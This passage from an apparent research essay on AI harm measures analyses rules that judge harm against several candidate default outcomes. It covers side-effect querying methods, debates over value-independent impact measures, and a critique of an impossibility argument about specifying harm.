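| Action | Candidates: no treatment, treatment 1 | Candidates: all three options |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.5 − 0.30λ | 0.5 − 0.40λ |
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.16λ |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 − 0.16λ | 0.8 − 0.16λ |

With two candidate defaults, the agent picks treatment 1 whenever λ is positive. With three, it cannot choose between the treatments, but it never leaves the patient untreated, however large λ is. A ban with a low tolerance would have ruled out every action.

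The agent gives up any fixed limit on harm. Under the formula of Richens and colleagues, it accepts an extra unit of harm whenever it expects more than 1 + λ extra units of benefit, or more than 101 units at λ = 100. Even then, an agent that overestimates the benefit of its task by enough will accept any amount of harm. A penalty can match a cap in one setting, as the HIV study notes, but the match does not carry over to a new one. If harmful options bring more benefit there, the same λ allows more harm, while a cap would keep the same limit.

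### Removing candidates

Another approach is to shrink the set of candidate defaults as evidence comes in, which tolerances, weights and penalties don't do. In machine learning, selective classification lets a program decline to answer when it is unsure. One version keeps every hypothesis that fits the evidence and answers only when they all agree. If the correct hypothesis is among them, it agrees with every answer the program gives, so every answer is right. The share of cases the program answers is called its coverage.

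Suppose the candidate default utilities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the utilities of outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent could always have brought about a better outcome. An outcome is then harmful if its utility is below the default. To narrow the set of candidates, the agent asks a person whether an outcome with a utility of 0.5 would be harmful.

| Evidence | Surviving candidates | Coverage | Share of outcomes that the any-default rule permits |
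|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 is harmless | 0.2, 0.4 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.5 is harmless, and so is 0.3 | 0.2 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.5 is harmful | 0.6, 0.8 | 80% | 20% |

Either answer about 0.5 doubles the coverage, but the agent gains freedom only if the answer removes the most demanding candidate. If the person says that 0.5 is harmful, the agent learns that its caution was justified and is allowed to do no more than before.

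With default actions, it is harder to tell which question will help. In the treatment example, treatment 2 is the only candidate whose removal immediately makes an option available, so asking the doctor about either of the others would waste time unless another question followed.

CIVeX includes a similar rule for uncertainty about facts. An action may run only if it passes under every graph on a list of causal graphs that might be correct. Rovai shows that if the true graph is on the list, adding more graphs does not raise the upper limit on the chance of running a harmful action. The experiments used one graph at a time, so they don't show how much a longer list would reduce coverage.

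### Choosing which questions to ask

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) gives the best-developed method for choosing such questions. The paper describes a robot that has to turn off a switch at the far end of an office but doesn't know whether it may dirty a carpet, move a box or open a door on the way. The robot treats each of these changes as forbidden until a person permits it. This resembles the any-default rule, since the possibility that someone objects is enough to rule out a change.

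The robot chooses its question as follows:

1. It finds the best route on the assumption that it may change everything it is unsure about. This route crosses the carpet.
2. It supposes that some of the changes found so far are forbidden and finds the best remaining route. Without the carpet, it would move a box and open a door.
3. It repeats this until no new changes turn up. It never needs to ask about a change that no route on the list involves. In the office example, this rules out one box and one door.
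4. It considers every question that covers a fixed number of the remaining changes. For each one, it works out the largest amount by which another question of the same size could have served it better. It asks the question for which this amount, the maximum regret, is smallest.

For example, suppose the robot has a safe route that takes 12 minutes. Crossing the carpet would take 4 minutes and opening the door would take 8, but the robot can ask about only one. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is forbidden and the door was allowed, so it loses 12 − 8 = 4 minutes. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is forbidden and the carpet was allowed, so it loses 12 − 4 = 8 minutes. The robot therefore asks about the carpet, since its worst-case loss is smaller.

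Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 simulated trials on a grid of 36 squares with ten carpets. Their algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. It also beat the best known shortcut, by the widest margin when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, the choice of questions hardly mattered.

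Their approach builds on *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009), in which Regan and Boutilier asked people about rewards instead of side effects. Policies chosen by minimax regret came much closer to the best achievable result than policies chosen for their worst-case performance. The agent can also stop asking once its maximum regret is acceptably small. A designer who used this stopping rule for candidate defaults would have a limit on lost usefulness without settling every disagreement.

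The 2018 method is for a robot that already has a safe route and searches for a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), by the same three researchers, covers a robot that starts without a safe route, as an agent does when all its options are flagged. The robot asks one question at a time until it finds a safe route or can prove that none exists.

Suppose a robot can take one of two routes, one involving changes A and B and the other A and C. The chance of permission is 50% for A and 60% each for B and C. A robot that starts with the change most likely to be allowed asks 2.24 questions on average. A robot that starts with A asks 1.7 on average, because a refusal rules out both routes. In simulations with up to 14 carpets, two quick methods based on this idea needed almost as few questions as the best possible strategy, which took about 41 seconds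 per question to compute.

Both papers assume that the person understands the question and answers correctly, and that permission for one change reveals nothing about another. The robot is safe whatever the person wants until it asks a question, after which its safety depends on the answers. If a person wrongly approves 2% of the changes they are asked about, the chance of at least one mistake in ten approvals is 18%. People would probably make more mistakes on questions about defaults than on questions about carpets, since most have never had to decide what a drug should be compared with.

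The person who answers may also not be the one at risk. In the spa task, the agent could ask the colleague whether to go ahead with the booking, but the risk is to Mei Lin, who would be in the hot tub.

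## How much value specification the scheme saves

With a range of candidate defaults, designers don't have to identify the right one. They still have to decide which defaults to include, how good or bad each outcome is, and how much harm to tolerate. How much work the scheme saves depends on how hard it is to identify the right default compared with making these other decisions.

### Covering the right default

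Suppose exactly one of 1,024 possible defaults is right, and each is equally likely to be that one. Identifying it takes 10 bits, or ten yes-or-no questions, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. If the defaults are already sorted into 16 blocks of 64, identifying the block that contains the right default takes only 4 bits. Designers who use the whole block as their candidate set can leave the other 6 bits undecided. The any-default rule still misses no harm relative to the right default, provided the utilities and the causal model are right.

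A larger block saves more bits but makes the agent less useful. The table's figures hold if each mistaken default wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, independently of the others.

| Size of candidate set | Bits needed | Harmless actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0% |
| 8 | 7 | 7% |
| 64 | 4 | 47% |
| 1,024 | 0 | over 99.9% |

Similar defaults give similar verdicts, so in practice their false alarms would overlap and the loss would be smaller. Even so, the agent can do almost nothing if its designers leave the default completely unspecified.

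The scheme saves less when people already lean toward one default. If one of the 1,024 defaults has a 50% chance of being right and the others share the rest equally, naming the right default takes about 6 bits on average and naming its block takes about 2.8. Naming only the block therefore saves about 3.2 bits, compared with 6 when all the defaults are equally likely.

The count also assumes that someone has sorted the defaults sensibly. Describing an arbitrary set of 64 out of 1,024 takes about 341 bits, far more than naming a single default, because there are so many possible sets. Medicine already has customary categories, such as placebo and standard care, that provide much of this sorting, but there are fewer ready-made categories for a household robot.

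Defaults can also carry information about people's values, so that nobody has to write it down. Lindner and colleagues divide an agent's reward into one part for its task and another for how it should treat everything else. The second part is harder to write because it has to cover whatever might happen beyond the task. But people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so penalizing the agent for changing it roughly approximates the second part. This saves work only where people are content with how things are.

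A covering set can fail if the comparison is wrong. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that must decide whether to bomb a camp without knowing whether it holds refugees or a rebel group that is about to kill them all. The drone bombs the camp, which turns out to hold the refugees. If it had not bombed the camp, the rebels would have killed the same people, so a plain comparison with not bombing shows no harm. An any-default rule with that default would not count the attack as harmful, unless the measure accounted for pre-emption or the set also included bombing the rebels' camp.

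### Deciding what is plausible

Deciding which defaults are plausible often means taking a side in the dispute that the range was supposed to leave open. Beckers and colleagues, for example, treat the argument over euthanasia as a disagreement about the default. If the set includes one default that makes euthanasia harmful and another that makes it harmless, the any-default rule forbids it and the all-defaults rule allows it, so the designer settles the question by choosing the rule.

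Even "no treatment" can refer to more than one default. Richens and colleagues describe a trial in which patients receive either treatment 1 or no treatment, and the untreated patients get additional care. Suppose 80% of patients survive with treatment 1, 65% with only the additional care, and 50% with no care at all. Treatment 1 then improves survival by 15 percentage points compared with additional care, or 30 compared with no care. Richens and colleagues think people asking about the treatment usually want the comparison with no care. A designer could include both comparisons in a range, but would first have to notice that there are two.

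Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, makes a similar point about utility functions in the discussion under his post *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*. A commenter suggests that an AI that divides the world into natural categories would probably not treat a utility function as reasonable if it assigned an astronomically large penalty to something like turning on a yellow light. Armstrong agrees that the function is unreasonable and says this is his point, since designers have to define "reasonable" at least partly for such proposals to work. The same applies to an instruction to consider every reasonable default.

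Fixing one default in advance means making these judgments when writing a contract. Chen's insurance scheme, for example, leaves out the agent's internal reasoning and the text it generates, so an operator worried about what a chatbot says to vulnerable users would need a different boundary.

The treatment example shows how much depends on the list of candidate defaults. Its three options can form seven candidate sets. The table shows which actions each rule permits. The any-default and all-defaults rules use zero tolerance, and the weighted rule uses equal weights and a tolerance of 0.07.

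| Candidate defaults | Any-default rule | All-defaults rule | Weighted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | no treatment, treatment 1 | no treatment, treatment 1 | no treatment, treatment 1 |
| Treatment 1 | treatment 1 | treatment 1 | treatment 1 |
| Treatment 2 | treatment 2 | treatment 2 | treatment 2 |
| No treatment, treatment 1 | treatment 1 | no treatment, treatment 1 | treatment 1 |
| No treatment, treatment 2 | nothing | all three | treatment 2 |
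| Treatment 1, treatment 2 | nothing | treatment 1, treatment 2 | nothing |
| All three | nothing | all three | treatment 1 |

The patients and the value of survival are the same in every row. Under the weighted rule, a hospital whose candidates are no treatment and treatment 2 may give only treatment 2. If it adds treatment 1 to the list, it may give only treatment 1. Someone who wanted a particular verdict could often get it by choosing which candidates to list, without openly stating what matters to patients.

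### The utility function is still needed

Richens and colleagues' measure of harm requires a causal model, a utility function, a default and, optionally, a set of causal paths to consider. Using a range of defaults removes only the need to choose a single default. They note that an analyst who doesn't know the causal model can still calculate an upper limit on the harm, which is cautious in much the same way as the any-default rule. With either technique, the analyst must still specify the utility function.

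Specifying the utility function can take much more information than specifying the default. The tuberculosis example has six outcomes, which designers could rank in 720 ways. Picking one ranking takes about 9.5 bits, nearly as many as picking one of 1,024 defaults. With 20 outcomes it takes about 61 bits, so the 6 bits that a block of 64 defaults saves would be a small part of the total. A ranking may not be enough, since Sawant and Stensrud reversed the order of the three options by changing the outcomes' scores without changing their ranking.

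People also disagree about utilities, and listing more defaults doesn't settle those disagreements. Beckers and colleagues mention one over how much to discount the utility of future generations. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm a century from now counts for about a nineteenth as much as the same harm today. *Quantifying Harm* adds the problem of how to treat risks to several people. Suppose one policy is certain to harm one person in a group of 100, while another gives each of them a 1% chance of the same harm. The expected number of people harmed is one in both cases, but many people find it worse to single out one victim. If the system treats a 1% chance as zero, the second policy counts as harmless. If it gives that chance five times its normal weight, the second policy counts as five times as harmful as the first.

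A longer list of baselines also can't reveal a loss that the measure doesn't score. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and receives a penalty for the mass of waste it releases, compared with a baseline in which the plant is shut. If one reaction releases 10 tonnes of mostly toxic waste and another releases 50 tonnes of oxygen, the AI prefers the toxic reaction. Adding other baselines with less than 10 tonnes of waste wouldn't change that preference. With a heavy penalty, the AI would shut the plant, and with a light one it would still release the toxic waste. The same penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

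Designers could instead add up changes in several sources of value, each with its own weight. Such a measure could distinguish poison from oxygen. However, Lindner and colleagues regard choosing those sources as an open problem, because designers can omit a source just as they can omit something from the original objective.

The problem is clearest when every available action is a candidate default. If harm is a difference in average utility and the tolerance is zero, only actions that maximize expected utility pass. Designers then don't have to specify a default, but any error in the utility function can change which actions pass. Suppose treatment 1 leaves survivors slightly weakened, so designers score them at 0.95 instead of 1. The treatment's average is then 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, below the 0.80 for treatment 2, so only treatment 2 passes. If designers also score the survivors of treatment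 2 at 0.9, its average falls to 0.72 and only treatment 1 passes.

If the only default is no treatment, both treatments pass whichever scores the designers choose, except that Treatment 1 would fail if they scored its survivors below 0.625, since 0.8 × 0.625 equals the 0.50 average for untreated patients. A modest default therefore lets designers make fairly large mistakes about utility without changing the verdict. Adding more demanding defaults removes this margin for error.

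With the full set, the agent's own task also hardly matters, because its task reward can only break ties among the actions that are best for the person the rule protects.

### Can a measure do without values?

Researchers on side effects once hoped for an impact measure, a measure of how much an agent changes the world, that would need no information about what people value. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued in online discussions that it is hard for an impact measure to have all three of these properties:

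- Objectivity: it does not depend on human values.
- Safety: it prevents every catastrophic plan.
- Usefulness: the agent can still do useful things.

One of Shah's examples is a penalty that rules out every departure from inaction. This penalty is objective, and it is safe if inaction is safe, but it makes the agent useless. Shah says he believes the claim but has not proved it. He finds the reasoning strong enough to want anyone proposing a new measure to explain why it doesn't apply. Alexander Turner, who developed attainable utility, replied that claims about all possible measures need particular care. It is often hard to tell whether something is impossible or nobody has yet seen how to do it, and he had worked on his own measure for only two months.

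Candidate sets face the same conflict. If every available action is a candidate, nobody has to judge which defaults are plausible, but the any-default rule may be useless and the all-defaults rule is unsafe. A shorter list can make the any-default rule cautious and useful, but choosing the list requires a value judgment. Even the full list isn't objective in Shah's sense, because the comparisons use a utility function.

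Victoria Krakovna, who developed relative reachability, largely agrees with Shah. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she said that an impact measure probably can't both ignore values and be useful. She recalled an example from Armstrong in which a robot might knock a bucket of water into a swimming pool. If the bucket holds ordinary water, people may not care, but if it holds some special kind, the spill matters. The robot needs to know something about people's preferences to tell the difference. Krakovna wasn't sure how much she liked this example but accepted the general point.

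She also doubted that independence from values was very important. Designers can put information about preferences into the features a measure tracks or the weights it gives to different states. The usual reply to Shah therefore requires only that a measure need less information about preferences than a system that learns people's values in general. Armstrong accepts this lower standard. He thinks a low-impact agent needs some information about preferences, because of cases like the bucket, but not all of it, because people with very different values can agree about what counts as low impact.

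The best argument that a range of defaults reduces the need to specify values is that people can agree an action is harmful even when their values differ. Two doctors may disagree about how to weigh survival against side effects and still agree that it is harmful to kill a patient who would have recovered without treatment. Designers don't need to settle their disagreement if a check only has to prevent such cases. The saving is smaller when the check also has to decide between two reasonable treatments, because that decision depends on the values the doctors dispute.

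Krakovna was uncertain whether building preferences into an impact measure would be easier than learning values in general, but she suggested that a separate term for low impact could also make the reward function easier to interpret. A set of candidate defaults could have the same advantage. A hospital can read a list of three defaults and object to one of them, which it can't easily do with a learned model of what patients want.

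Turner once listed independence from values among the properties an impact measure should have. He reasoned that such measures are useful mainly when attempts to teach an AI human values fail, so a measure based on the same learned values could fail at the same time. He later wrote that he no longer endorsed grading impact measures by that list. This doesn't show that he accepted Shah's claim, and his worry about shared failures still applies, because a harm check that uses the same mistaken utility function as the agent's objective will miss any harm the function fails to count.

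### The impossibility argument

A more formal argument would rule out any complete description of harm, whatever information designers supply. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, uses *O* for the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and *I* for the information in a system's specification. The entropy H(*O*) measures in bits how uncertain the true classification is. The mutual information I(*O*; *I*) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem states that

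I(O; I) < H(O)

If this is correct, some uncertainty about harm always remains. The proof sketch starts from the premise that harm is external to the specification and so contains information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would make the two quantities equal, which would mean that the specification fully determines what is harmful. Young concludes that these statements contradict each other and that a perfect specification is therefore impossible.

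The first step assumes the conclusion. Something can be external to a description and still match it exactly. Suppose a situation is harmful if and only if a machine's temperature is above 100 °C, which is true half the time, and the specification contains exactly that rule. Both quantities then equal 1 bit, so the strict inequality is false.

Later in the year, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) based the result on externality and the data processing inequality, a standard theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. The inequality shows that I(*O*; *I*) cannot exceed H(*O*), but it allows them to be equal, so externality is still needed to rule out equality. The later version also limits the result to cases where H(*O*) is above zero, because the original inequality would otherwise require I(*O*; *I*) to be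 negative.

Young's argument is more persuasive about ambiguity. People may use "harm" for physical injury, emotional distress or economic damage, and Young measures the spread of meanings as

H(S) = −Σ P(m) log P(m)

where P(*m*) is the probability of meaning *m*. With three equally likely meanings, this is about 1.6 bits, and with 1,024 equally likely defaults it is 10 bits. If the right meaning depends on something the specification doesn't record, such as who is asking, then the specification cannot always give the right answer. This is a good reason to expect gaps, though it doesn't prove that every specification must have them.

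The theorem would not rule out the covering approach even if it were correct, because it concerns specifications that perfectly separate harmful from harmless actions. A covering set only has to avoid missing harmful actions. For example, a rule that flags every action misses no harmful ones, even though it contains no information about which actions are harmful.

The difference also shows up in Young's proposed score for comparing systems, I(*O*; *I*) divided by H(*O*). A higher ratio is supposed to mean better alignment. Suppose 100 of 1,000 actions are harmful.

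| Rule | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions flagged | Young's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 300 | 0.31 |
| Permissive | 10 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Reversed: flags only the harmless actions | 100 | 900 | 1.00 |

The ratio scores the permissive rule higher than the cautious one, even though the permissive rule lets ten harmful actions through. It also gives a perfect score to a rule that is always wrong, because someone who knew the labels were reversed could recover the correct ones. Designers of a safety check need to count missed harms and false alarms separately.

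A covering set doesn't fully avoid the practical problem that Young describes. One of the paper's examples is a robot that obeys every rule its designers wrote but causes psychological harm, which was not on their list. A range of defaults built only from physical outcomes would miss that harm too. The guarantee holds only if the set contains the right default, and the system cannot confirm that by examining the set.

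Ambiguity about what it means to minimize harm can also make an AI less useful. Young imagines an AI that must treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. Minimizing the largest harm to any individual means treating the one, while minimizing total harm means treating the five. A cautious rule that included both meanings would flag both choices.

Young recommends designing systems to recognize their uncertainty and act carefully when it is high, which resembles the any-default rule. The later paper adds physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach, which work regardless of what its software does. Once they are in place, these limits need no definition of harm, but someone still has to set them, for example by deciding how fast an ambulance may drive.

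### What each rule asks of designers

Suppose again that designers choose a block of 64 defaults from 1,024, and know only that the right default is in the block. The three rules then give them different protection.

| Rule | What including the right default guarantees | What else designers must know to avoid missing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Any-default | no missed harm above the tolerance | nothing more about the defaults |
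| All-defaults | no false alarms | that no candidate clears an action that is harmful relative to the right default |
| Weighted | neither | how much each candidate should count |

Under the all-defaults rule, the 4 bits protect the agent's usefulness but not the people it might harm. To protect people too, designers would have to check the other 63 candidates and remove any that are too lenient, which they can hardly do without knowing what the right default would flag.

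The weighted rule can require the most specification. With 64 candidates, designers must choose 63 weights, and the last is fixed because the weights add up to 1. If each choice takes 4 bits, the weights take 252 bits, compared with 10 bits for naming the right default. Equal weights don't have to be specified individually, but they give the right default a weight of only 1/64. An action with a harm of 1 relative to that default and 0 relative to the others then has an average harm of about 0.016, so a tolerance of 0.05 would permit it.

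When the defaults are utilities, the any-default rule depends only on the highest candidate and the all-defaults rule only on the lowest, so designers need less information. Suppose the right default is 0.6, the candidates are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the agent could always have brought about an outcome of at least 0.8. With zero tolerance, the any-default rule flags every outcome below 0.8. It catches all the harm but also flags harmless outcomes from 0.6 up to 0.8. To use it safely, designers only need a value they are sure isn't too low. The all-defaults rule flags only outcomes below 0.4, so it misses harm from 0.4 up to 0.6. It would be safe only if the lowest candidate were at least 0.6.

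The weighted rule can give the right verdicts here, but only with the right tolerance. With equal weights, an outcome of 0.6 has an average harm of (0 + 0 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.067. A tolerance of exactly that amount flags every outcome below 0.6 and nothing else. But designers could calculate this tolerance only if they already knew the right default was 0.6.

The rules also need different information about utility. With counterfactual harm and zero tolerance, any chance that the person would have done better under a default counts as harm. The any-default and all-defaults rules then depend only on how designers rank the outcomes, so designers don't need to specify how much worse one outcome is than another. At zero tolerance, the weighted rule flags every action that is harmful relative to any candidate with a positive weight, which makes it the same as the any-default rule. To behave differently,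 it needs a positive tolerance and therefore numerical scores.

In practice the other two rules usually also need a positive tolerance. Finding one by trial and error can be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues discuss this problem for the weight on an impact penalty, where the useful range can be very small. A designer might start with a heavy penalty and reduce it in fixed steps until the agent does its job. If one step is larger than the useful range, the agent can go straight from doing nothing to doing damage.
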